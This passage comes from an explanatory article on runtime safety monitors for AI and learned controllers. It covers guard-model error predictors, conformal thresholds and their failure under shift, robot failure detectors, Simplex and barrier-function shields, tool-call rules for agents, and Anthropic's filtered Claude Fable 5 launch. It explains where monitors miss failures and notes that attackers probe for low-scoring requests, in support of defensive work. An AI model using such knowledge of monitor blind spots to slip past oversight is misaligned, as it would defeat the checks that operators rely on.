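where e(x) is the list of activations near the network's output, μ_c the average list for class c, and Σ a table of how much the activations vary. In a direction where the variance is 9, a gap of 3 counts as 1. Where the variance is 0.25, the same gap counts as 36.

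Distance can't reveal a difference that the network never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance, because nothing in training had required the network to tell dogs from cats. Larger networks learn more distinctions, but even the largest one tested left an error of over 5% on a hard test, and no score based on its activations could remove that error. Most directions in the activations are also irrelevant to any given kind of unfamiliar input. Keeping only the relevant ones raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar inputs, and the choice did not carry over to other kinds.

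*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking for the internal features that the network's position estimate depends on. An image can look normal and produce a high-confidence estimate even when those features are absent. This monitor would discard such an estimate even if it were correct, which is defensible in an aircraft.

Engineers can also train several models and measure how much they disagree. Total uncertainty, measured in bits, is the average uncertainty of the individual models plus their disagreement. If two models each give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", the total is one bit and the disagreement is zero. If one gives 100% to "cat" and the other 100% to "dog", the total is again one bit, but all of it comes from disagreement.

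This score misses errors that the models share, and models trained on the same data are likely to share many. Li and colleagues add that more training data makes models agree more but doesn't make strange inputs any rarer. Their experiment varied only the last layer of one network, so it is weaker evidence about separately trained models, but the reasoning applies to them too.

The last approach is to train or instruct a second model to predict the first one's errors. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, did this for three guard models. The second model receives a text and the guard's verdict, and predicts whether the verdict is right. The researchers tested the second model on each of 13 safety datasets in turn, after preparing it on the other twelve. The table shows the most accurate predictor for each guard, which in every case was GPT-5.4 with written instructions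 and ten examples.

| Guard model | Guard's accuracy | Predictor's accuracy | Share of guard's errors caught | Datasets with a gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84% | 72% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% | 61% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% | 62% | 9 of 13 |

These gains may simply reflect that GPT-5.4 is a better filter than the guards. A guard's verdict can only be "safe" or "unsafe", so predicting whether it is right amounts to giving a second verdict. Some errors were missed by all the predictors, and for two of the three guards a small fine-tuned predictor did slightly worse than trusting every verdict.

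Error predictors also depend on the examples they are trained on. Li and colleagues found the same when they trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Each of these scores still needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets one from a sample of cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose engineers want false alarms on at most 5% of the cases that the guarded system gets right. They collect 99 such cases, sort the doubt scores, and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm on any new score above it. For n calibration scores and an error target α, the rank to take is

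k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

The reasoning needs only counting. Together with the new case there are 100 scores. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It triggers a false alarm only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. In general,

P(new score ≤ threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

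The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would leave the probabilities unchanged. Under that assumption, it holds for any score, even random numbers, though a monitor that used random numbers would miss about 95% of failures. To limit misses as well, engineers need a calibration sample of failures.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration samples that engineers might have drawn. With 99 scores, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 44% of possible samples, even when the premise holds exactly. The 5% is also an average over different kinds of case, so one group of users may get far more false alarms than another. With fewer than 19 scores, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

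The same calculation can support selective answering, in which a system answers some questions and declines the rest. The system scores each candidate answer, for example as one minus the model's probability for it, and keeps those at or below the threshold. With a 10% error target, the kept candidates include the correct answer at least 90% of the time. An operator might let the system answer when one candidate remains and send the question to a person when several do.

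### When new cases stop resembling the calibration cases

The premise can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only how they ran eight small language models. They changed the numerical precision of the weights, which operators often reduce to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how much probability the model gives its most likely answers.

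On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the models ran at four-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, and the target was for the answer sets to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. With thresholds calibrated under those same settings, they did so 90.2% of the time. With thresholds from the other eleven combinations of settings, the rate fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst.

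A hypothetical example suggests why temperature matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one a 27% probability at a temperature of 1. The correct answer's score is then 0.73, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps it in the set. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability falls to 12% and its score rises to 0.88, so the same threshold removes it.

MMLU-Pro was the worst of the four datasets. Under the same settings, the average on CommonsenseQA, an easier set of questions, fell from 91.2% to 82.7%, and a set of phone commands stayed within a few points of the target. The researchers have no way to predict which changes will do harm. They could restore the 90% in nearly all cases by calibrating under every combination and using the largest threshold, but this produced larger answer sets, so an operator who answers only when one candidate remains would answer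 less often. An operator who controls the settings can instead recalibrate after changing them.

Changes in the traffic are harder to repair. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that answer only when a confidence score is high enough. A system received a certificate when labelled cases showed that few enough of its answers were wrong. With a limit of 10% wrong answers and 95% confidence, 29 answers without an error are enough, because a system with a 10% error rate would get 29 right in a row only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). A system whose true error rate is 5% needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of a certificate. If the operator wants separate certificates for fifty groups of users, each group needs 450 cases, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%.

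They then raised the share of requests outside a virtual assistant's abilities to 30% of the traffic for the model that routes requests to it. Only 75.3% of the old system's answers were right, against a target of 90%. Reweighting the calibration cases to match the true new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the answer rate fell to 45.5%. An operator would have to estimate the mix, and with an estimate, 86.7% of answers were right and the answer rate was 68.7%.

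In a second test, the researchers turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Reweighting can't correct for this because the requests are unchanged. When they changed 5% of such answers, recalibrating on newly labelled cases brought the share of right answers to 91.3%, with an answer rate of 51.7%. When they changed 10%, no repetition produced a certificate. Withholding one seems correct, since errors in a tenth of the confident answers use up the whole error allowance.

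However, the old certificate is not withdrawn automatically when the traffic changes, so somebody has to label new cases and repeat the test. One monitor labelled 5% of traffic to look for such changes. It detected a milder change, affecting 2.5% of confident answers, within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

### Failure detectors for robots

Robots raise the same problem, with less time to react. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built VLA-TuG, a detector that reads such a model's activations and scores the risk of failure at every step. They trained it only on the steps before each failure, so that it would learn warning signs instead of what a failed attempt looks like. The detector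 adds about 0.12 milliseconds per step.

The researchers rated early detection on a scale where 100 is perfect, considering only false-alarm rates up to 40%. VLA-TuG is meant to detect failures under unfamiliar conditions, but it was less reliable under those conditions, scoring 67.8 on familiar tasks and 39.0 on tasks that required a new skill. The best competing learned detector scored 30.1 on the new-skill tasks.

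To set the monitor's threshold, they specified a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch in time. Their procedure tests candidate thresholds on calibration runs and returns one only if it meets both targets with 90% confidence. For most targets, it returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, each with its own split of the data. A conformal method always returned a threshold, but its thresholds met the false-alarm target in only 57–71% of experiments on familiar tasks and at most 21% on unfamiliar ones.

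Podolinsky and colleagues say existing methods can give a false sense of safety. The drop on unfamiliar tasks is a real failure, but the figure for familiar tasks is weak evidence for their claim. A conformal guarantee holds on average, so individual thresholds can be expected to miss the target fairly often. In the example with 99 scores, only about 56% of thresholds would meet it.

When the new procedure returned a threshold, both targets held in every experiment on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of experiments and the detection target in 57–90%. This comparison favours the new procedure because it leaves out the experiments in which the detector was too weak to certify. There were also so few experiments that a single one can move these percentages by ten points or more, and the researchers call them trends. The procedure returns no threshold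 when the detector performs poorly on familiar tasks, but it cannot detect that the robot has since moved to an unfamiliar one.

### Whether to withdraw the guarantee

A monitor without a guarantee is better than one with a false guarantee, mainly because people act on the claim. An operator who believes that 90% of answers are right may remove the human review that would have caught the rest, but would know to keep it if there were no certificate. Avoiding false guarantees lowers the share of queries the system can answer. Priye and colleagues measured this share for a certified system on four tasks, with one model for each.

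| Task | Model's success rate | Answer rate at 70% target | At 80% | At 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing software tools | 83% | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Moderating comments | 89% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Recommending items | 76% | 100% | 65% | 32% |

The model answers less often partly because it has to prove that it meets the target. The tool-choosing model is right 83% of the time, so it could answer everything and still meet an 80% target. Its certified answer rate was only 79%, because a limited sample can't always show that the target is met. Faulkner and colleagues found a similar reduction for guard models. Even with the best error predictors, they could keep only 37.5–52.0% of verdicts if errors among those kept were to stay within 15%.

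Whether the exact repair is better than the estimated one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the virtual assistant test, out of 1,000 requests, the estimated repair would give about 596 right answers and 91 wrong ones, and the exact repair about 425 and 30. The exact repair therefore loses roughly 170 right answers to avoid about 62 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 2.75 times as much harm as passing on a request that the system would have answered correctly. A wrong medical diagnosis easily meets that threshold, but a wrong film recommendation probably doesn't.

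An operator can also keep a monitor running after withdrawing its guarantee. A robot's failure detector may still catch many failures even if it doesn't pass certification, so the operator can keep its alarms, drop the claim about their error rate, and limit the robot to slower or less dangerous work. How often a system can decline to answer depends on what takes over when it does. A virtual assistant can pass a request to a person, but an aircraft just above the runway can't wait for a person and needs a backup controller that is ready to act.

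## Building a shield that overrides a learned controller

An alarm is little use when a wrong action does damage within a second. A shield therefore checks each proposed action and replaces it with a safe one if it fails the check.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write the common form as a function

u_act = S(x, u_des),

where x is the state of the system (such as its position and speed), u_des the action the controller proposes, and u_act the action the machine carries out. The function has to keep the system within its safety limits and otherwise stay as close as possible to the proposed action. It doesn't depend on how the controller works inside, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without verifying the shield again. Hobbs and colleagues add that a shield is no substitute for having some confidence in the controller.

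Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall, with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s². Its braking distance is

v² / 2B = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m,

where v is the speed and B the braking rate. At 24 m from the wall the car hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states, in which nothing has gone wrong yet, from safe states, from which the system can keep things from ever going wrong. For this car any distance above zero is allowed, but only distances of at least v²/2B are safe. Shield designs differ mainly in how they work out which states are safe and in what they do at the edge.

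### Solving a game in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues treat safety as a game and compute the safe states before the system runs. Engineers first write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It can express a limit, such as a minimum water level in a tank, or a rule that depends on past events, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds once it opens. They also build a coarse model of the environment with a finite number of states. In each turn of the game, the environment makes a move and the system responds with an action. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state.

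For the car, let each turn last half a second, so that full braking cuts the speed by 4 m/s per turn. The computation starts from the crash and works backwards. A car at 4 m/s needs 1 m to stop, so it has lost if it has less than 1 m left. A car at 8 m/s covers 3 m during a turn of full braking and then needs another 1 m to stop from 4 m/s, so it has lost if it has less than 4 m left.

| Speed | Distance covered in one turn of full braking | Shortest safe distance |
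| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m/s | 1 m | 1 m |
| 8 m/s | 3 m | 4 m |
| 12 m/s | 5 m | 9 m |
| 16 m/s | 7 m | 16 m |
| 20 m/s | 9 m | 25 m |

The shield allows any action that leads to a state from which the system can still win. At 20 m/s, the system covers 10 m if it holds its speed for one turn. The shield allows this at 36 m from the wall, because 26 m remain, but forbids it at 34 m, because only 24 m would remain. Within its model, the shield interferes as little as possible, since it forbids an action only if safety could no longer be guaranteed afterwards.

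Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can act before the learned controller, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe. Both arrangements also work during training, when a controller that learns by trial and error would otherwise try dangerous actions.

This method requires a model that errs on the side of caution, and it can require a lot of memory. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies shields that also limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The shields calculate these from the car's recent positions, and the paper proves that limiting jerk requires storing three past positions. On a road divided into 100 positions, that allows up to a million histories. The paper's fastest method handles the limits in order,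 discarding histories that break the speed limit before it considers acceleration.

### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex architecture, which goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha, relies on a safety controller simple enough to verify. A complex controller does the normal work, the safety controller stands by as a backup, and a decision module chooses between them. *S3A* (2012) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. For the cars, the safety controller can be a single instruction to brake fully.

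The decision module has to switch while the safety controller can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which adds a margin for how far the state can change before the next check. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 m between checks, so the module should switch at 27 m. The margin must be larger if the controller wants to accelerate. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the exact condition for a train that has to stop before a fixed point. The train may accelerate at rate A for a time T only if the distance left is at least

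vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating, and the last is the braking distance from the new speed. For the car, with A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the total is 27.5 m.

The switching module needs a separate rule for returning control to the learned controller. Suppose the car brakes for 0.1 seconds from 27 m. It is then 25.04 m from the wall at 19.2 m/s, just outside the 24.96 m switching distance for that speed. A module that checked only the switching distance would return control immediately and take it away again moments later. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module waits until the system is both safe and stable before returning control.

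Simplex performs worse whenever the safety controller is in control, and engineers have to prove in advance that this controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

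### Correcting an action as little as possible

A Simplex shield either accepts an action or replaces it completely. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a formula h(x) that measures the safety margin, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, with d the distance to the wall,

h = d − v²/2B.

The shield requires every action to satisfy

ḣ + γh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a positive constant. At the edge h is zero, so the margin can't shrink any further. Away from the edge it can shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left, so it never falls below zero.

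The distance falls at rate v, and the speed changes with the acceleration a. This gives ḣ = −v − va/B, and the condition becomes

a ≤ B(γh/v − 1).

The shield then looks for the action closest to the proposed one:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ + γh ≥ 0,

within the limits of the machine's motors and brakes. For the car, this means taking whichever is lower, the proposed acceleration or the limit. With several motors it is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can usually solve quickly. The table gives the limit for the car at 20 m/s, in m/s², with negative numbers meaning braking.

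| Distance to wall | Margin h | Limit with γ = 1 per second | Limit with γ = 4 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | 24 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 | 8 |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 | 0 |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 | −8 |

A low γ makes the car brake early and gently, while a high γ leaves the controller alone for longer and then makes the car brake hard. Both are safe if the model is right, but a high γ leaves less room for error if it isn't.

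*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The main difficulty with the method is finding a valid h. Distance alone wouldn't work for the car because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the acceleration, so the inequality wouldn't constrain braking.

### Keeping a way out

A predictive filter needs no such formula, because it simulates what would happen next. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, built one that works as follows:

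1. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. From there it simulates many sequences of further actions, each of which ends in a safe state such as standstill.
3. If at least one sequence avoids a collision, the filter allows the proposed action and stores that sequence.
4. If none does, it carries out the next action of the sequence it stored earlier.

If the filter allows the first action, the system has a stored fallback from then on. The simulation has to cover more time than the vehicle takes to stop. The car takes 2.5 seconds when braking at 8 m/s² and 5 seconds at 4 m/s².

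The filter may also intervene needlessly because it missed a safe sequence. With 757 sequences per step, Park and colleagues can be practically certain that it intervenes only when at most 10% of the sequences its sampler might draw are safe. That percentage depends on the sampler, which may rarely draw the sequences that would work. On one simulated course, the filter intervened from 4,672 starting positions when its sampler explored several directions. It intervened from 5,730 when the sampler concentrated on a single direction, and the robot got stuck in the test run. Drawing ten times as many samples with the better sampler reduced its figure only to 4,549.

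The researchers also applied the filter to a learned controller that sets the speeds of cars at an intersection, and ran 100 simulated test cases for each number of cars.

| Cars | Cases with a collision, no filter | Cases with a collision, filter | Cases in which the filter intervened | Needless interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 | 23 |

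With five cars, the filter intervened in 23 of the 85 cases that would have ended well anyway, a false-alarm rate of 27%. No collisions occurred, which is encouraging, but with only 100 cases the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%. The filter also had the simple equations that governed the cars' motion.

### Why judging by the backup makes a filter overcautious

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that rely on a known backup manoeuvre. It examines the states in which each filter stays inactive, passing on the proposed action unchanged.

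- A backup control barrier function (backup CBF) simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and applies barrier inequalities along the whole path. It stays inactive if the proposed action satisfies all of them.
- Model predictive shielding simulates the proposed behaviour for one time step and the backup after that. It stays inactive if this path is safe.
- A method called gatekeeper tries many switching times, up to several seconds ahead. It stays inactive if the backup would work after any one of them.

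Since gatekeeper also tries the switch after one step, it stays inactive wherever model predictive shielding does. Kim and colleagues prove that it also stays inactive wherever the backup CBF does, except possibly at the edge of that region.

Suppose the car approaches a level crossing 10 m wide, where it may drive but must not stop, and its backup is to brake fully. When the crossing is 26 m away, driving on for 0.1 seconds and then braking would stop the car 1 m into the crossing. Model predictive shielding therefore brakes now, and it would never let the car across, because one more step followed by braking always ends on the rails. Driving on for 0.6 seconds and then braking would stop the car 37 m ahead, 1 m beyond the crossing, so a filter that tries this switching time lets the car continue. Model predictive shielding blocks this safe crossing because it checks only an earlier stop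 that the car does not need to make.

Kim and colleagues ran two simulations with five trials each. In the first, a robot had to get through a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it. Its backup was to retreat into a side pocket. In the second, a car drove along a clear lane, and its backup was to change to an empty lane on the far side of an occupied one.

| Filter | Hallway: controller left alone | Hallway: goal reached | Highway: controller left alone | Average computing time, hallway / highway |
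| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |

Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel cut its times to 1.3 and 3.0 ms. One of the researchers, Dimitra Panagou, helped develop gatekeeper, and the team chose scenarios that bring out its advantage. But the proof doesn't depend on the scenarios.

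The extra freedom requires the filter to predict the controller's behaviour further ahead. Model predictive shielding has to predict one time step, while gatekeeper searched up to 10 seconds ahead in the hallway. Predicting that far is feasible for the simple controllers in these tests, but much harder for a neural network that reacts to camera images, because the filter would have to predict the images too. If the car at the level crossing slows down after 0.3 seconds and the filter didn't predict it, the car may no longer have a safe place to stop.

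### When the model is wrong

The proofs behind these shields are about a model of the machine. Suppose the shield brakes at exactly 25 m, but the road allows only 7.5 m/s² instead of 8. The car reaches the wall at

√(v² − 2bd) = √(400 − 2 × 7.5 × 25) = 5 m/s,

where b is the actual braking rate and d the distance. An error of about 6% in the braking rate leaves the car with a quarter of its speed. On a slippery road that allows 4 m/s², it hits the wall at about 14 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it is about a different road.

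*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to include model error in a proof. Engineers can assume that the error stays within fixed bounds, and the guarantee then covers every case within them. They can also describe the error with a probability distribution, and the guarantee then holds with a stated probability. This estimate can be overconfident if the model has the wrong form.

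Fixed bounds make the shield conservative all the time. If it assumes from the start that the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it intervenes 50 m from the wall, and on a dry road full braking would then stop the car 25 m short. Where the road ahead is clear for only 25 m, the same assumption limits the car to about 14 m/s, although it could safely drive at 20 m/s on a dry surface.

Feng and colleagues reduce this cost by starting with cautious bounds and tightening them as the machine measures its own behaviour. In their train example, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield counts on a braking rate of

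θ_low × B − φ_high,

using the lowest plausible θ and the highest plausible φ. Suppose the car starts with θ_low = 0.6 and φ_high = 0.8 m/s². It can count on 4 m/s² and needs 50 m. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.95 and lower φ_high to 0.1, it can count on 7.5 m/s² and needs 26.7 m.

This works only if θ and φ are constant and the engineers know how noisy the measurements are. The bounds only tighten, so a car that learned them on dry road would keep using them on ice. For a railway track whose slope varies, Feng and colleagues let the bound loosen again as the train moves, using a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Ice can begin within a metre, so a similar limit for road grip would be hard to justify. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) also proposes adaptation to make barrier functions less conservative, and tests it on cruise control.

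### When no safe correction exists

If an obstacle appears 15 m in front of the car, the margin h is −10 m, and with γ = 1 the barrier inequality requires braking at 12 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The optimisation then has no solution, so engineers have to decide beforehand what the shield will do in that case. Braking fully still reduces the impact speed from 20 to 12.6 m/s, which removes 60% of the car's kinetic energy.

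*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a series of fallbacks for a robot whose proposed actions all fail the check. The robot first makes a safe stop. If that fails, it backs up to the last state in which it had an acceptable action, then searches for new actions, and finally asks a person to take over. These fallbacks help when the controller has merely failed to propose an acceptable action, but they can't help the car at 15 m, because it can no longer stop safely.

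Frequent fallbacks also make a robot useless, so Zhong and colleagues, who work for a robotics company, want developers to report how often each one occurs, alongside the collision rate. They use a learned model to rank the actions that pass the check. In 600 simulated episodes, this raised the success rate by 7 percentage points over the shield alone. The ranking helps the robot finish tasks, but only the shield and the fallbacks provide a guarantee.

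### Late answers and shared sensors

A correct check can arrive too late. If the shield's check at 25 m takes 0.3 seconds, the car has covered another 6 m by then and hits the wall at 9.8 m/s. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can void it. In the highway simulation by Kim and colleagues, the backup CBF averaged 27.9 ms, within the 50 ms between checks, but a single slow calculation could still exceed that limit.

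Engineers can widen the margin to cover the longest possible delay. If that delay is 0.3 seconds, the shield intervenes at 31 m. They can also compute the answers in advance, as in the safety game, but this takes more memory and requires a coarser model. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex that moves the safety controller and the decision module to a separate chip, so that they keep running when the main computer fails. This requires building and maintaining extra hardware.

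A separate chip doesn't help if both controllers rely on the same wrong measurement. In the standard Simplex design, according to *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive the same sensor data. If a distance sensor reads 10 m too high, a shield set to intervene 25 m from a wall won't act until the wall is 15 m away. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe a similar hypothetical case in which a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and has too little time to stop. They also warn that if a learned model uses the same internal representation to predict the future and judge actions, it can get both wrong together.

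The obvious remedy is to give the shield its own sensor, preferably of a different type. This adds cost, and whenever the sensors disagree, the shield has to risk either a false alarm or a miss. A larger margin covers ordinary measurement error, but not an obstacle that the sensor doesn't detect. Zhong and colleagues explicitly exclude sensor blind spots from their guarantee.

### Checking the tool calls of a software agent

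Ramnauth and colleagues argue that developers should treat software agents like robots, as systems that move from state to state, and use a separate mechanism to keep them within bounds. The simplest such mechanism is a fixed rule that checks every tool call before it runs.

Suppose an agent books travel with a budget of €1,000. The rule blocks any payment that goes to an unapproved recipient or would exceed the budget, and substitutes a question to the user. The money left works like the margin h, and the rule can compute exactly how a payment will change it. The rule can also account for future costs. If the traveller is abroad and the flight home costs €250, an agent with €300 left may spend only €50 on anything else. Having €200 left would be within the budget but would strand the traveller, much as a car 24 m from the wall hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. Rules with memory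 also work for agents. For example, a rule can block an agent from sending messages outside the company after it has opened a confidential file.

Software is in some ways easier to shield than a car. A rule against paying unapproved recipients blocks such a payment whatever led the agent to propose it, so unlike a filter for planted instructions, the rule doesn't have to recognise an attack. Software also has no momentum, so refusing a call usually stops the agent safely, except in cases such as when it is halfway through moving a database.

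The main objection is that many harms can't be written as an equation. Ramnauth and colleagues give "do not escalate conflict" as an example of a rule that people understand but a program can't easily check. The same sentence may comfort one person and upset another, and a conversation can drift into harm through steps that each look acceptable. Some tools are also so general that the text of a call doesn't show what it will do. A command line can run almost any program, so the shield's designer would have to forbid most uses or trust the agent.

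Ramnauth and colleagues deal with this by having a second model judge each proposed action against written constraints. They have used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They acknowledge that it offers no absolute guarantee, because it has to estimate the state of the conversation and because social norms are hard to put into operational terms. These deployments therefore provide little evidence about how well strict rules on tool calls would work.

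The analogy holds for limits that a program can check from the call and a reliable log, such as spending, recipients and permissions. A check on a message's content is a filter that will miss some violations, so calling it a shield would suggest a guarantee it doesn't have. An agent can use both kinds of check if developers follow a rule that Zhong and colleagues set for robots, which lets the learned part choose among actions the fixed rules allow but not approve any they reject.

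## Setting the threshold and deciding what follows an alarm

The operator of a filter has to decide what score should trigger an alarm and what to do with the requests that trigger one. The two decisions depend on each other, because a false alarm does less harm when the response is gentler, so the operator can set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

### The cost rule

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Let C_miss be the cost of letting a harmful request through and C_FA the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping a request is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so it costs (1 − p)C_FA on average. Letting it through costs pC_miss on average. Stopping is cheaper when

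(1 − p)C_FA < pC_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is a 50% chance that the request is harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, and the operator should stop even a request that is 99.98% likely to be harmless.

Consider again the filter that sorted 1,000 requests into groups in which 75%, 25% and 1.25% were harmful.

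| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Groups to stop | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between 1/3 and 3 | 75% only | 40 | 20 |
| Between 3 and 79 | 75% and 25% | 10 | 110 |
| More than 79 | All three | 0 | 900 |

At a ratio of 10,000, this filter should block every request, because it can't identify any group in which fewer than 1 in 10,001 requests are harmful. High stakes and a coarse filter therefore lead to blocking a whole subject. Reopening the subject without accepting more risk requires a filter that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

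The rule also works in reverse, so an operator who stops everything above 1% is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one chose that number.

### Why the rule can give the wrong threshold

The rule assumes that p is calibrated. Suppose a filter scores a group of requests at 0.005%, half the threshold, but 0.05% of them are actually harmful. The operator will let them through, although the rule would stop them if the score were accurate. Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests in a group are harmful, an operator has to label about 30,000 of them and find none harmful. Attackers also look for requests that the filter scores low, so the frequency of harmful requests in last month's traffic may underestimate the frequency in next month's.

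Disagreement about how much harm each kind of error does is harder to resolve. If one person thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 1,000,000 times as bad, their thresholds are about 0.1% and 0.0001%. They can't find out who is right by measuring the filter. For a biological weapon, they have to estimate the harm mostly from imagined scenarios, since there are few past losses to count.

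False alarms and misses also harm different people. A false alarm harms the researcher whose harmless question goes unanswered, while a miss mostly harms the public. Both errors harm the company that chooses the threshold, through lost customers and lost trust. In cybersecurity, a false alarm can also make people less safe if it stops a defender from finding a flaw before an attacker does.

### Claude Fable 5 launches with a wide margin

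Anthropic made this choice publicly on 9 June 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a filter triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

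Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It said it now blocks most biology and chemistry requests because it is worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models have become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Without being trained for the task, they did better than specialised protein models. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

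Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) goes further than the launch announcement and says that the company blocked almost all biology queries. It says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocking this broadly follows from the cost rule when the filter is coarse and a miss could be catastrophic, provided that the model's other uses are valuable enough to justify releasing it.

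Anthropic also gave the filters a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A margin reduces ordinary misses and gives some protection against deliberate evasion. Many bypasses unlock only one narrow behaviour, which may fall within the margin and not be dangerous.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate could vary widely by profession. A biologist could get the weaker model in nearly every session while most other users never noticed the filters.

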